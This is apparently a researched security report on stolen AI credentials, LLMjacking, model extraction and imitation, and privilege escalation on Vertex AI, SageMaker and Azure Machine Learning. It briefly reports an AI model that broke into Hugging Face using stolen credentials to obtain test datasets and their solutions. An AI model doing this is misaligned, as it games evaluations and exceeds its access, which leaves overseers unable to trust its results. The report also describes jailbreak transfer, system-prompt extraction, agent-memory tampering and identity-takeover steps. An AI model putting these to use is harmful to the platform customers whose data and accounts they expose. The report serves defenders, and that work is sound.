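Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that after the Cursor theft, the attacker used one of the credentials to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace on October 29. The copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor.

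David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses, though each company traces its own loss to Fireworks.

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the intruder was an AI model looking for test datasets and their solutions. OpenAI reports that the model used stolen credentials, among other means.

No thief in these cases is known to have used a stolen login to take a finished, valuable model and then run or sell it. The X-Force studies don't describe such a theft either. Hawkins and Thompson write that attackers are "likely motivated" to steal weights, which is a reasonable guess.

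The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Companies often have a legal duty to report the loss of personal data, as Uber did to several US states, but there is usually no similar duty for weights. Even a company that knows it has had an intruder may need weeks to work out what they took. Fireworks needed about a month to find that the October 6 intrusion had affected datasets and weights. On November 2, it told Notion about a small set of exposed data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Six days later, it gave Notion the final dataset, which contained customers' chats.

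## What can a thief do with a key that only lets them query a model?

Many stolen keys don't let a thief list a company's models or open its storage. They work only on the inference interface, where a program sends an input to a model and receives the output, as the bank's payment system does with its fraud model.

Such a key has two main uses. The thief can run a language model at the victim's expense, which is called LLMjacking, or use a model's answers to reconstruct or imitate it. Investigators have found LLMjacking at many companies, but most evidence on reconstruction comes from researchers' experiments.

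### How LLMjacking works

Providers usually charge for a language model by the number of tokens it reads and writes. These tokens are short chunks of text, unrelated to access tokens. The API key identifies the account to charge, so anyone who holds the key can spend the owner's money. In *LLMjacking*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) compares the key to a credit card number.

Thieves also want to hide behind someone else's account. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out that the big providers close accounts they link to malicious activity, and that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. With a stolen key, that trail leads to the victim. Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024, found thieves selling access to people whom providers had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries.

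The first thieves Sysdig observed used models the victim had already enabled. Later in 2024, thieves began enabling models themselves. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over 100000 day* reports more than 85,000 requests on July 11, 2024 to Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers. Sysdig estimated that an attack using the most expensive models could cost a victim over $100,000 a day.

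### Google's findings

By 2026, investigators were seeing real charges of that size. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), from Google, draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's investigations company, handled that year. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and some organisations were charged a total of $1 million before they cut off the intruder. These are the worst cases, so they don't show what a typical victim loses.

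The attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, such as service account keys, GitHub access tokens and active session tokens. Many of these credentials allowed much more than querying a model. One group collected companies' AI keys from public GitHub repositories and tested each by asking a model for one token of output. The tests cost almost nothing, and Marc David reports that the victims' detection tools missed them.

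Another group, which Google calls UNC6993, used a misconfigured service account key to get into a cloud account, then gave itself access to a language model. It also ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a group of AI users. Through the portal, the attackers sent these people to a genuine AI service and persuaded them to paste their session data into the attackers' page. The data included a working access token, so the attackers didn't need the password or the second factor.

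Several victims had never switched on the AI services that the attackers used, so even a company that uses no AI could receive a large bill for it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of such a service as a critical incident.

### How thieves resell access

Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in selling it. Google calls the sellers' systems "LLM Mixers". A mixer works much like a company's own AI gateway, except that the keys are stolen and the users are paying subscribers. If a victim revokes a key, the mixer can switch to another key.

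Google believes a service called Jet Night, which sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys. Sugue describes a service at the same price that left one victim with almost $1 million in costs. Covering that bill would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions, so the price makes sense only if someone else pays for the usage.

In one of Google's cases, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of over 17 a second. Another attacker created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to track the attack's cost.

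Unit 42 calls the resale services "transfer stations" and has found many of their advertisements on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Many of the customers are developers who just want cheaper access. But the operator can read their prompts, search them for secrets, or send them to a worse model than the one advertised.

Unit 42 has investigated cases in which attackers added an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. That is close to Google's highest figure, and both companies may have counted some of the same victims. Both also sell services to companies worried about such attacks. But an experiment supports the claim about speed. The security company Entro leaked AWS keys on purpose, and strangers first tried them after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest, according to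 GBHackers (2025).

Attackers can use some AI systems without a stolen key because the owners have left them exposed to the internet. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in December 2025 and January 2026 in which attackers looked for such systems and sold access to them. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. That figure shows how much demand there is for other people's models, but it doesn't measure credential theft.

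### An intruder who had to subscribe first

A key that can only run models is limited to the ones available to the account. An intruder with broader permissions can add more. The security company Fortinet investigated such a case, which Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, reported in September. The intruder had a leaked AWS access key with full administrator permissions and no expiry date. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, a repost of Fortinet's report, gives the sequence:

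1. The intruder used the leaked key to create a new user in the victim's account.
2. They subscribed to one or more models through AWS Marketplace, where AWS customers buy other companies' products.
3. They ran the models, and AWS charged the victim.

An administrator's key can open or delete almost anything in an AWS account, but Fortinet describes no theft of data or model files in this incident. The intruder apparently found it more useful to use AI at the victim's expense.

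The extra steps also gave the victim more chances to notice the attack. Creating a user and accepting a purchase agreement both leave control-plane records, and a company should know whether it meant to buy a new model. A thief who uses a model the company already runs doesn't create these records.

### Why the bill is often the first alarm

LLMjacking doesn't usually disrupt the victim's own programs unless the thief uses up the account's quota. Red Sky Alliance notes that a single fraudulent request to Bedrock looks just like a legitimate one. Bedrock doesn't record the contents of requests unless the customer turns on a separate log.

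A pattern of requests can look suspicious before the bill arrives. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a detection rule for a long-lived key that lists the available models and then runs one. Programs in production rarely do this, since they usually have temporary credentials and are already configured to use a particular model. Almost all companies eventually look at their bills, but many have no such rule installed and nobody watching for its alerts.

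A thief can run up large charges before the customer sees them. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit on an account's usage, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work. They charge for the usage at the end of a billing period. A customer can check the running total sooner, but it lags behind actual usage because the provider has to collect usage records from many machines and apply the right prices. AWS typically updates the figures behind its budget alerts every 8 to 12 hours. At $100,000 a day, a thief could run up $50,000 in charges between updates that are 12 hours apart.

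A thief can also delay the warning or make it less obvious. If the stolen account has enough permissions, they can remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts. They can also spread their requests over several regions, the separate groups of data centres that a cloud company runs. AWS sets many of Bedrock's limits separately for each region, so a thief who uses several can spend more, and a company that checks only its usual region may miss most of the spending. AWS teaches investigators with a case in which an attacker exploits a web application, collects credentials and uses them on Bedrock in multiple regions.

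Unit 42 adds that victims have little chance of getting the money back, and that a large enough bill could bankrupt a small company.

Academic research has paid little attention to the problem. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models. Only five dealt with availability and cost, and none of the 50 defences in the review was designed to protect either. The attacks in those five studies mostly use inputs that make a model do more work than it should, which is different from LLMjacking. The shortage of academic research is one reason so much of the evidence on LLMjacking comes from companies that sell protection against it.

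### Recovering a model's weights from its answers

A thief who can only query a model can still learn something about its weights, because the model's answers depend on them. Zhou and colleagues distinguish exact extraction, which recovers some of the real weights, from functional imitation, which trains a new model to behave similarly.

Exact extraction works best on simple models. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), with tests on services from Amazon and BigML. Suppose that the bank's fraud model is a logistic regression, a common and simple type. It takes *d* numbers that describe a payment, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability of fraud, *p*. This gives the equation

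ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

The thief chooses the *x* values and the endpoint returns *p*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and the constant. Each query gives one linear equation in these *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. For a model with 30 inputs, 31 queries give the thief an almost perfect copy.

This assumes that the endpoint returns a precise probability and that the thief knows the model's type and how it processes inputs. An endpoint that returns only "fraud" or "not fraud" reveals much less per answer, so the thief needs many more queries.

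Large language models have billions of weights in many layers, and nobody can solve for them all this way. But Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered one layer, the embedding projection layer, from some of OpenAI's models. This layer is a large table of weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers by this table to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens.

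The model computes all those scores from the much shorter internal list, so if the list has 2,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker tries. Carlini and colleagues found the length of the list by collecting scores for many prompts and counting the independent ways in which the scores varied. They also recovered the table of weights from the pattern of variation, except that they couldn't tell which of many equivalent coordinate systems the model used.

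Extracting the last layer cost less than $20, and the researchers estimated that doing the same to the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The last layer can't run without the others. In Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta published, the equivalent layer holds about 2% of the weights.

The attack also needed an interface that returned token probabilities or let users adjust them, and providers later restricted those features. Zhou and colleagues, who searched for studies up to June 2026, describe no method of recovering a complete production language model through queries.

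### Training an imitation

A thief who can only query a model can still train an imitation of it without having any of the original weights. They send the model many inputs, save its answers, and train another model to give similar ones, often starting from a model anyone can download. Ordinary text answers are enough, so restricting access to the model's output probabilities doesn't stop this.

The imitation behaves somewhat like the original, but how closely is disputed. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gudibande and colleagues found that imitations of language models mostly picked up the original's style and little of its knowledge or ability. An imitation could therefore sound as confident as the original while getting more answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this limits the threat to the most advanced models.

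That conclusion may be too reassuring, because the study is old for this field. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had made much smaller models considerably better at mathematics and programming by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model and could use all of R1's written reasoning. Many providers now hide their models' reasoning from customers. According to Zhou and colleagues, this reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the answer, so an outsider may lack most of the material that made DeepSeek's method work.

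Imitating the bank's fraud model would probably be easier, since it does only one task. The thief would still need realistic descriptions of payments to send it, and the imitation would be least reliable for kinds of payment they hadn't tried.

Even a poor imitation can help someone attack the original. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used open models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. The same strings worked on GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of attempts and on GPT-4 in 46.9%, although the researchers had not used either model to find them. A fraudster could likewise test payments offline against an imitation of the fraud model instead of a stolen copy. The bank would still reject some of the payments that passed the test, but the fraudster may need only a few to succeed.

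A stolen key makes imitating a model cheaper because the victim pays for the queries. Unit 42 warns that rival states could use transfer stations to train their own models on leading models' answers, though it gives no confirmed case. The operator of a transfer station is even better placed to do this, because it could keep copies of the prompts and answers that pass through its machines from thousands of subscribers.

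Queries can also reveal information other than the weights. Zhou and colleagues report that simple requests reliably extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model. Models also sometimes repeat their training data. Fine-tuning data is at greater risk because there is less of it and it is more repetitive. If a company fine-tuned a model on customers' letters, a thief with only a query key might be able to recover parts of them.

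### Querying compared with copying

Reconstructing a model from its answers is mainly useful to a thief whose stolen key doesn't give access to the model's files. Customers of the big language-model providers normally have keys of this kind.

| | Copying the files | Recovering weights through queries | Training an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to read the storage, or to download or export the model | An inference key and, for the cheapest attacks, precise probabilities | An inference key; ordinary answers are enough |
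| Cost | Little more than the download | A few dozen queries for a simple model; under $20 for one layer of some OpenAI models in 2024 | Many queries, plus the cost of training a new model |
| Fidelity | Exact | Nearly exact for simple models; only one layer of a large language model | Approximate, and weakest where the thief asked least |
| Traces | A few requests to list and read files, or an export record | A series of unusual queries | Many queries and usually a higher bill |

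Imitating a model by training another on its answers leaves the most traces, but they are hard to interpret. A victim who finds half a million unexplained calls to Bedrock knows that someone used the account. Unless they had already turned on logging of requests and responses, they probably can't tell whether the thief was selling access to a chatbot or collecting training data for a competing model.

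## How does a low-privileged user take over the platform's own identity?

In the thefts described so far, intruders could mostly do only what the stolen credential allowed. An intruder who can run code on a machine-learning platform may get much further, because the platform gives running code its own identity, often with far broader permissions than the person who started the code.

### How the takeover works

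The details differ between platforms, but the steps are much the same:

1. The intruder signs in with a stolen credential that lets them start a workload, change one or open a command line inside one. The workload may be a training job, a notebook, a deployed model or an AI agent.
2. The platform attaches an identity to the workload so that it can read data and save results.
3. Code inside the workload requests a token for that identity from the metadata service.
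4. The intruder uses the token to do whatever the identity may do.

At the bank, for example, training jobs may be able to read payment records that the data scientists can't open. If a thief submits such a job with a data scientist's login, the platform checks only whether the data scientist may start jobs, and the storage service checks only whether the job's identity may read the records. Both checks succeed, so the job can read the records even though the data scientist can't.

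This is a confused deputy attack, in which a weaker party gets a powerful program (the deputy) to use its power on that party's behalf. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) applies the term to Google's Vertex AI because the attacker gains permissions that they didn't need in order to start the attack. The attacker also gets the deputy's token, which they can use elsewhere, and they can request another as long as their code is running.

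The takeover also makes the thief harder to trace. The request that started the job is in the data scientist's name, but the storage logs record the job's identity.

The difference between the user's permissions and the job's is often deliberate. Google Cloud tells customers that a workload's own identity determines what it can access, "not the permissions of the principal that created the resource". Platforms differ in how carefully they control who can use that identity. On AWS, a user needs separate permission to pass a role to a job. Google has a similar rule for service accounts that customers attach, but not for the service agents that Google attaches by default.

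Three studies of Vertex AI from between November 2024 and March 2026 show what can follow from this. Unit 42 published two of them, and the security company XM Cyber published the third, by Shparaga and Hasson. Both companies sell cloud security products. The researchers attacked test systems, and none of the studies reports a criminal using these methods.

### Starting a training job

Vertex AI runs custom training jobs in a tenant project, which Google manages and keeps separate from the customer's own. In Unit 42's 2024 study *ModeLeak*, researchers submitted a job that gave them a command line on the machine running it. The only permission they needed was the one to create custom jobs. Their commands ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, Google's default identity for training code.

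The service agent could read every BigQuery table in the customer's project. It could also create, read, change and delete the contents of every storage bucket there. At the bank, that would include the payment records, the fraud model and everything else in those tables and buckets, even data unrelated to machine learning.

A start-up script on the machine also pointed the researchers to some of Google's internal repositories of container images. They downloaded images that their original account couldn't access, but they couldn't work out how much else was exposed.

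Many users can create jobs. Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell* suggests the Vertex AI User role as one way to get this permission, so an ordinary data scientist may well have it. An attacker who phishes a data scientist with this permission would need no further access.

The damage may also extend beyond one project. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* tells customers whose data is in a different project to give the service agent access there. Anyone who takes over the service agent gets that access too.

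The service agent that manages notebooks has permission to create custom jobs, so an intruder who obtained its token might also be able to use a job to take over the Custom Code Service Agent. None of the three studies tested this.

Unit 42 and SC Media report that Google fixed both issues in *ModeLeak*, but neither explains what Google changed. The service agent kept its broad permissions. In July 2026, Google Cloud's list still included permission to change and delete stored files, change BigQuery tables and request tokens for other service accounts.

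By then, Google Cloud was warning customers that the permission to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" and effectively gives "editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery. The March 2026 version of the page has no such warning, so Google seems to have added it well over a year after Unit 42 published its findings.

### One deployed model that exposed the others

Unit 42's second attack began with a model instead of a training job. A model on Vertex AI can come with a container image, which runs when someone deploys the model. The researchers altered an ordinary model to run their code, added it to a test project's model registry and deployed it to an endpoint.

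In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker publishes the altered model on a public site, and a company's data scientist downloads and deploys it. This wouldn't require a stolen login, but an attacker who had one with permission to upload and deploy models could upload and deploy the altered model directly.

The researchers' code ran as the default account for serving predictions, which Google Cloud documents only as able to read the model's own files. In the test, it could read much more than that:

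- It could list three clusters of machines in the tenant project. The clusters ran Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, and Google had linked the account to permissions in Kubernetes as well.
- The researchers couldn't create, change or run anything in the clusters, but they could list the containers. This told them where to find the container images of other deployed models.
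- They downloaded those images, including some for models that other teams had deployed.
- The tenant project's storage buckets contained copies of the models deployed from the customer's project, and the account could read and copy all of them.

The buckets also contained adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google's console greyed out the export button for these models, even for their legitimate owner, but the researchers could copy the adapters. They used ID numbers to match the files to models in the customer's registry.

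Unit 42 argues, plausibly, that adapters could reveal sensitive information about the fine-tuning data, but it didn't try to recover any.

Customers can replace the default prediction account, but they can't change its permissions, and they don't manage the tenant project that contained the copies. Google's documentation gave customers no reason to expect that one model's account could read all the other models.

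### From Viewer to root

Companies give viewer roles to people who need to look at a system but shouldn't change anything. Shparaga and Hasson found that on Vertex AI, someone with such a role could take complete control of a machine.

The machine was part of a Ray cluster. Ray is open-source software that divides machine-learning work among many machines. One of them, the head node, coordinates the others. Google runs Ray clusters for its customers and by default attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node. The Vertex AI Viewer role includes permissions to list the clusters and see their details. Shparaga and Hasson found that those permissions were enough to open a command line on the head node from Google's web console.

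The command line gave them root access, which means full control of the machine. They used it to get the service agent's token, which let them read and write the company's files in storage and data in BigQuery, even though their role was meant for viewing clusters.

Google is stricter about training jobs. To open a command line on a colleague's job, a user needs permission to create, view and cancel jobs and, if the job uses a custom service account, permission to act as that account. The command line works only while the job is running, and only if whoever started the job enabled the feature.

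The command line on a training job has the permissions of the job's service account, and Google intends this. Engineers use it to check, for example, whether the job can read a particular bucket. But opening it requires permission to create jobs, so Google apparently regards it as equivalent to running code. On the Ray cluster, a viewer could do much the same thing without any such permission, which looks more like an oversight than a deliberate design.

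Google Cloud had already documented that code on a Ray cluster uses the Custom Code Service Agent when it connects to services such as BigQuery. A careful customer could therefore have known which identity the cluster used, but would have found it much harder to guess that a user with viewer access could act under that identity.

### When a token can't use a permission

The Custom Code Service Agent also has permission to request access tokens for other service accounts. In theory, an attacker who took over the agent could use this permission to act as any service account in the project, including some with permissions the agent lacks.

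Shparaga and Hasson found that a thief with the token from the Ray cluster couldn't use the service agent's IAM permission, because the token's scope didn't cover IAM operations. The scope did cover storage, logs and BigQuery, so it didn't protect the data there.

Lists of an identity's permissions can therefore exaggerate what an attacker could do. Unit 42 published such a list for the same service agent in 2024, and it includes the permission to request other accounts' tokens. But Unit 42 doesn't report using that permission, and XM Cyber's result suggests it might not have worked.

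Relying on the token's scope as a defence would still be unwise. Shparaga and Hasson's result is for a Ray cluster, and a token from another service may have a different scope. Permission to write to storage can also let an intruder run code elsewhere, as the next section explains.

### AI agents with broad permissions

Vertex AI Agent Engine hosts AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do and calls tools to do it. A tool might look up a customer's order or convert a price into another currency. Developers write the tools as ordinary code, so anyone who can change an agent's tools can run code with the agent's identity.

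Shparaga and Hasson tested this with permission to update an existing agent. They hid their own code in a currency-conversion tool, and it ran the next time the agent used the tool. A legitimate user's question could trigger the code, so an attacker wouldn't have to. The researchers didn't need access to the customer's storage, because the platform would accept the new code from a public bucket in someone else's account.

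The code ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the default identity for these agents. It could read the files in the project's storage buckets, all the chat sessions, and the memories agents keep between conversations. For a customer-service agent, the sessions and memories might include complaints, account details and anything else customers had typed. The service agent also had permission to change memories, so an intruder might be able to influence an agent's later answers.

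Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, describes an attack on the same service agent. The researchers deployed a new AI agent with a tool that fetched the service agent's token and included it in the AI agent's reply. With the token, they could read every file in the customer project's storage buckets.

Unit 42 could also see parts of Google's own systems. The token let them download the container images at the core of the agent service from private repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open. It also revealed other restricted images that they hadn't known about. In the tenant project, they found deployment files that referenced another restricted bucket, which the token couldn't open. The project also held the agent's code as a pickle file, a format that can run code when a program loads it. They didn't test whether an attacker could tamper with the file.

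The token's scopes were wide. They included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. This didn't expose anyone's email in the test, because the service agent has no permissions in those services by default. On the Ray cluster, by contrast, the identity held a permission that the scope blocked.

A customer could easily remove that protection without realising it. If a company shares a Drive folder with the service agent so that its AI agent can answer questions about the documents, an attacker with a stolen token might then be able to open the folder too. Google already requires similar sharing elsewhere on the platform, where customers who want to use a Google Sheets file as a BigQuery data source have to share it with a Vertex AI service account.

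### SageMaker notebooks and Azure machines

On SageMaker, an intruder can get into a notebook machine through its start-up configuration, a script that runs when the notebook starts and that administrators normally use to install software or change settings. Hawkins describes an attack that begins with AWS keys in an organisation's public GitHub account. The attacker stops a notebook, attaches their own start-up configuration and restarts the notebook. The script then gives them root access to the machine. The researcher Or Azarzar had already shown the attack through AWS's web interface, and Hawkins's team automated it.

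Hawkins focuses on the secrets, training code and data that an intruder might find on the machine. But code in a SageMaker notebook runs with the notebook's execution role, so the intruder should also be able to use that role's permissions.

This attack requires stolen keys with full access to SageMaker, so the intruder starts with more privileges than in the Ray attack. How much more they gain depends on the execution role. If the role has only the same SageMaker permissions as the stolen keys, they gain little beyond the contents of the machine, but if the company has also allowed the role to read a customer database, the intruder can read it too. AWS has observed that execution roles are often the broadest in use, which suggests the gain could be large.

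The attack is also fairly easy to detect. Anyone working in the notebook would notice it stop, and the new configuration would remain in the account until somebody deleted it. The next section covers how an intruder who can change code the machine already runs may be able to avoid both problems.

Azure Machine Learning has a similar weakness, because code on a machine can use any managed identity available there. The exposure depends on the roles an administrator has given each identity.

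Sharing a cluster increases the damage a stolen login can do. If the fraud team and the marketing team use the same cluster, the cluster's identity may need access to both teams' data. A login stolen from either team could then expose all of it.

Azure's option of running a job with the submitter's own permissions doesn't solve this by itself, because a thief could leave it off. The administrator also has to remove the cluster identity's access to the data.

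### The Azure Machine Learning flaws of 2025

The Azure risk just described comes from how a customer sets up identities. In 2025, Microsoft also disclosed three flaws in Azure Machine Learning itself that let users gain extra privileges:

- CVE-2025-49747 was a missing authorisation check. Microsoft's description, in the public catalogue of flaws that MITRE runs, is that it "allows an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network".
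- CVE-2025-49746 was an authorisation check that didn't work properly, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.
- CVE-2025-47995 was a weakness in authentication. Microsoft's one-line summary, reproduced in *CVE-2025-47995 Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, also refers to an authorised attacker.

An "authorized attacker" is someone who already has a valid account, such as an intruder with a stolen login. Such an attacker could have used the first flaw, which STAR Labs' *Azure Machine Learning* (2025) lists as easy to exploit, requiring only low privileges and no help from another user. It scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft rated it critical.

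Microsoft lists the flaw as "Not Exploited", so the company knew of no attacks that had used it. SentinelOne, a security company, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service itself and that customers didn't have to do anything.

Microsoft's descriptions are too short to show how an attack would have worked or which identity or data an intruder could have reached. It therefore isn't clear whether any of the three flaws involved a takeover like those on Vertex AI.

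### Vulnerability or intended behaviour?

Microsoft called its three flaws vulnerabilities. Google has responded to the Vertex AI findings in several different ways.

| Attack | Starting permission | Identity reached | What it exposed | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ModeLeak*, training job | Create custom jobs | Custom Code Service Agent | The project's storage and BigQuery data; some Google images | An unspecified fix; by July 2026, a warning about the permission |
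| *ModeLeak*, deployed model | Upload and deploy a model | Default prediction account | Other deployed models and adapters | Fixed |
| XM Cyber, Ray | View clusters | Custom Code Service Agent | Storage, BigQuery and logs | "Working as intended" |
| XM Cyber, Agent Engine | Update an agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Chats, memories and stored files | "Working as intended" |
| *Double Agents* | Deploy an agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Stored files; some Google images | Clearer documentation and a changed deployment process |

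Shparaga and Hasson report that Google described the services as "working as intended" but also passed the findings to its product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. They don't give Google's reasoning in detail.

Google's position is defensible, because a training service has to read training data, and anyone allowed to run code on it can do whatever that code can do. SageMaker and Azure work in much the same way. Customers can also replace the default identity with a service account that has fewer permissions, as Google recommended to Unit 42. On this view, the mistake is giving someone permission to create jobs or update agents without realising that it is permission to run code.

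But Google chose the defaults, which gave the service agents access to all the storage in a project when most jobs probably need only a few buckets. Customers also had little reason to think that permission to create a job would let someone delete unrelated files. Google later warned them about this, which is useful but also an admission that the permission's name doesn't make it obvious.

The case for Google is weakest for Ray, because the Viewer role isn't supposed to let anyone run code. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), an alert from Thailand's national computer security team, called XM Cyber's findings a high-severity vulnerability four days after they appeared. Google had avoided the word "vulnerability". The alert passes on XM Cyber's research and doesn't independently confirm it.

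*ModeLeak*'s deployed-model attack is also hard to blame on customers. The prediction account was in a project that Google managed, and it could do more than Google's documentation suggested. Google did fix that problem. Customers couldn't have prevented the exposure of Google's internal images either. Google assured Unit 42 that the service agent can't alter the images that customers' agents run on, which rules out the worst possibility, that one customer could attack all the others. Unit 42 doesn't report whether Google also stopped the service agent from reading them.

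When a provider accepts that something is a vulnerability, it can fix the service for every customer at once, as Microsoft did in 2025. If it calls the behaviour intended, each customer has to learn about it and change their own settings, and many will never read a security company's blog post or a long page of permissions.

Google has since made safer settings available for AI agents. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a separate identity for each agent, which by default can access models and the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. According to Google Cloud's comparison with service accounts, agents don't share these identities by default, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them. An intruder who took over such an agent could still read its chats, but couldn't open the company's storage buckets with the default permissions. Only agents that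 use the new kind of identity have this protection.

*Double Agents* also notes that Google changed the process for deploying agents, so Unit 42's original method may no longer work. Other ways of reaching the same service agent may still work.

Less seems to have changed for Ray. In July 2026, Google's documentation still listed the Custom Code Service Agent as the identity for code on Ray clusters. Customers can choose a different service account, but only under the advanced options, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. It is unclear whether someone with the Viewer role can still open a command line on the head node. Shparaga and Hasson advise companies to check who has that role and to give permissions for viewing clusters only to people who need access to the machines.

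## Why can permission to write to storage amount to permission to run code?

Machine-learning platforms keep scripts, notebooks and models as files in ordinary cloud storage and later run or load them. The code runs with the permissions of the job, the endpoint or the person who opened the file, regardless of who last changed it. An intruder who can write to the right folder can therefore choose what a more powerful identity runs, even without permission to start a job or deploy a model.

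Suppose the bank's nightly retraining job reads its script from a storage account, and an intern has permission to write to the same account to upload spreadsheets. The intern can't open the payment records, but the job can. Someone who steals the intern's login could add a few lines to the script and wait for the job to copy the records that night.

This is harder to notice than attaching a new start-up configuration to a notebook, because nothing has to stop and restart. The main trace is a changed file in a place where files change all day. However, the intruder has to wait for somebody else to run the file.

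Write access to a code repository creates the same problem. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker uses a stolen repository token to alter a project file. The company's automation fetches the new version and runs it on a SageMaker machine, which gives the attacker a command line there.

### Notebooks and pipeline scripts on Azure

Azure Machine Learning keeps notebooks in a file share in the workspace's storage account. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, published in January 2025 by the security-testing company NetSPI, showed that anyone who could read and write that share could add code to a colleague's notebook, whatever their permissions in Azure Machine Learning. The code ran the next time the owner or a scheduled pipeline ran the whole notebook. NetSPI could also hide the added code and its output in the editor, so the owner might not notice them.

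By default, Azure signs users in on their compute instances (single sign-on), so the code could act as the notebook's user. If the machine had a managed identity, the code could use that too. Microsoft had acknowledged that people who share a workspace can change each other's code. Its documentation was less clear that people with access only to the storage account could do the same.

NetSPI also found that someone with the Reader role on a workspace could obtain the storage account's key and use it to change notebooks. Microsoft fixed this, but people with permission to change the workspace can still retrieve the key.

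Later in 2025, Orca Security, which sells cloud security products, reported a similar attack on pipelines. A pipeline is a series of steps, such as cleaning data and then training a model. Azure Machine Learning creates a script to launch each step and keeps it in the workspace's storage account. Orca's researcher set up a test workspace with a scheduled pipeline and a user whose only permissions were to read and write data in that account. The user replaced a launch script, and the next scheduled run executed the replacement.

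What the user gained depended on the identities available to the machine:

- In the first test, the script read a secret from the workspace's key vault and printed it in the job's log. The log was in the same storage account, so the user could read it.
- In another, the machine had a user-assigned managed identity with permission to administer a second key vault outside the workspace. The script read a secret from that vault.
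- In the most serious test, the machine had a system-assigned identity and single sign-on was on. The script could act as the person who owned the machine, who was also an Owner of the whole Azure subscription. It made the storage-only user an Owner as well.

Few companies should have subscription Owners running everyday training jobs, so the third result is close to a worst case. But single sign-on was the default, and an administrator who sets up a machine for a team could easily create the same conditions.

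Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that the account "contains code and executables that run on your workspace computes", and tells customers not to give access to the account to anyone who shouldn't have access to the workspace's machines or identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* called the same behaviour a critical vulnerability.

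Microsoft's rule is coherent but easy to break by accident. Companies give people storage permissions to upload and download data, and nothing about a permission to write files suggests that it also lets someone run code. The rule also doesn't fully address Orca's findings, since the second key vault and the rest of the subscription were outside the workspace.

Microsoft changed Azure Machine Learning pipelines to run jobs from a snapshot of each step's code, so changing a script in storage no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. New code takes effect only after somebody registers or updates the step. Orca considers this essentially a fix, but still advises companies to restrict write access because a changed script could affect future jobs. Microsoft also promised to turn single sign-on off by default in a future version of the API.

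The snapshots wouldn't protect a notebook that its owner opens from the file share and runs by hand, so a leaked storage key, like the ones Surana and Fiser found, may still let a thief run code as well as steal files.

### Why loading a model can run code

A tampered model saved in pickle, a Python format common for models, can run code on the machine that loads it. Some other file formats are meant to hold only data, so a tampered copy could give wrong answers but couldn't do anything else to that machine.

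A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, which the loading program follows in order. Some instructions create simple things such as lists of numbers, while others import a function and call it with inputs from the file. Rebuilding a complicated model may require such calls. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the machine. Hadad (2026) points out in *Pickle in the Middle*, a study for Unit 42, that this happens during loading, before the program can check whether it has received a model.

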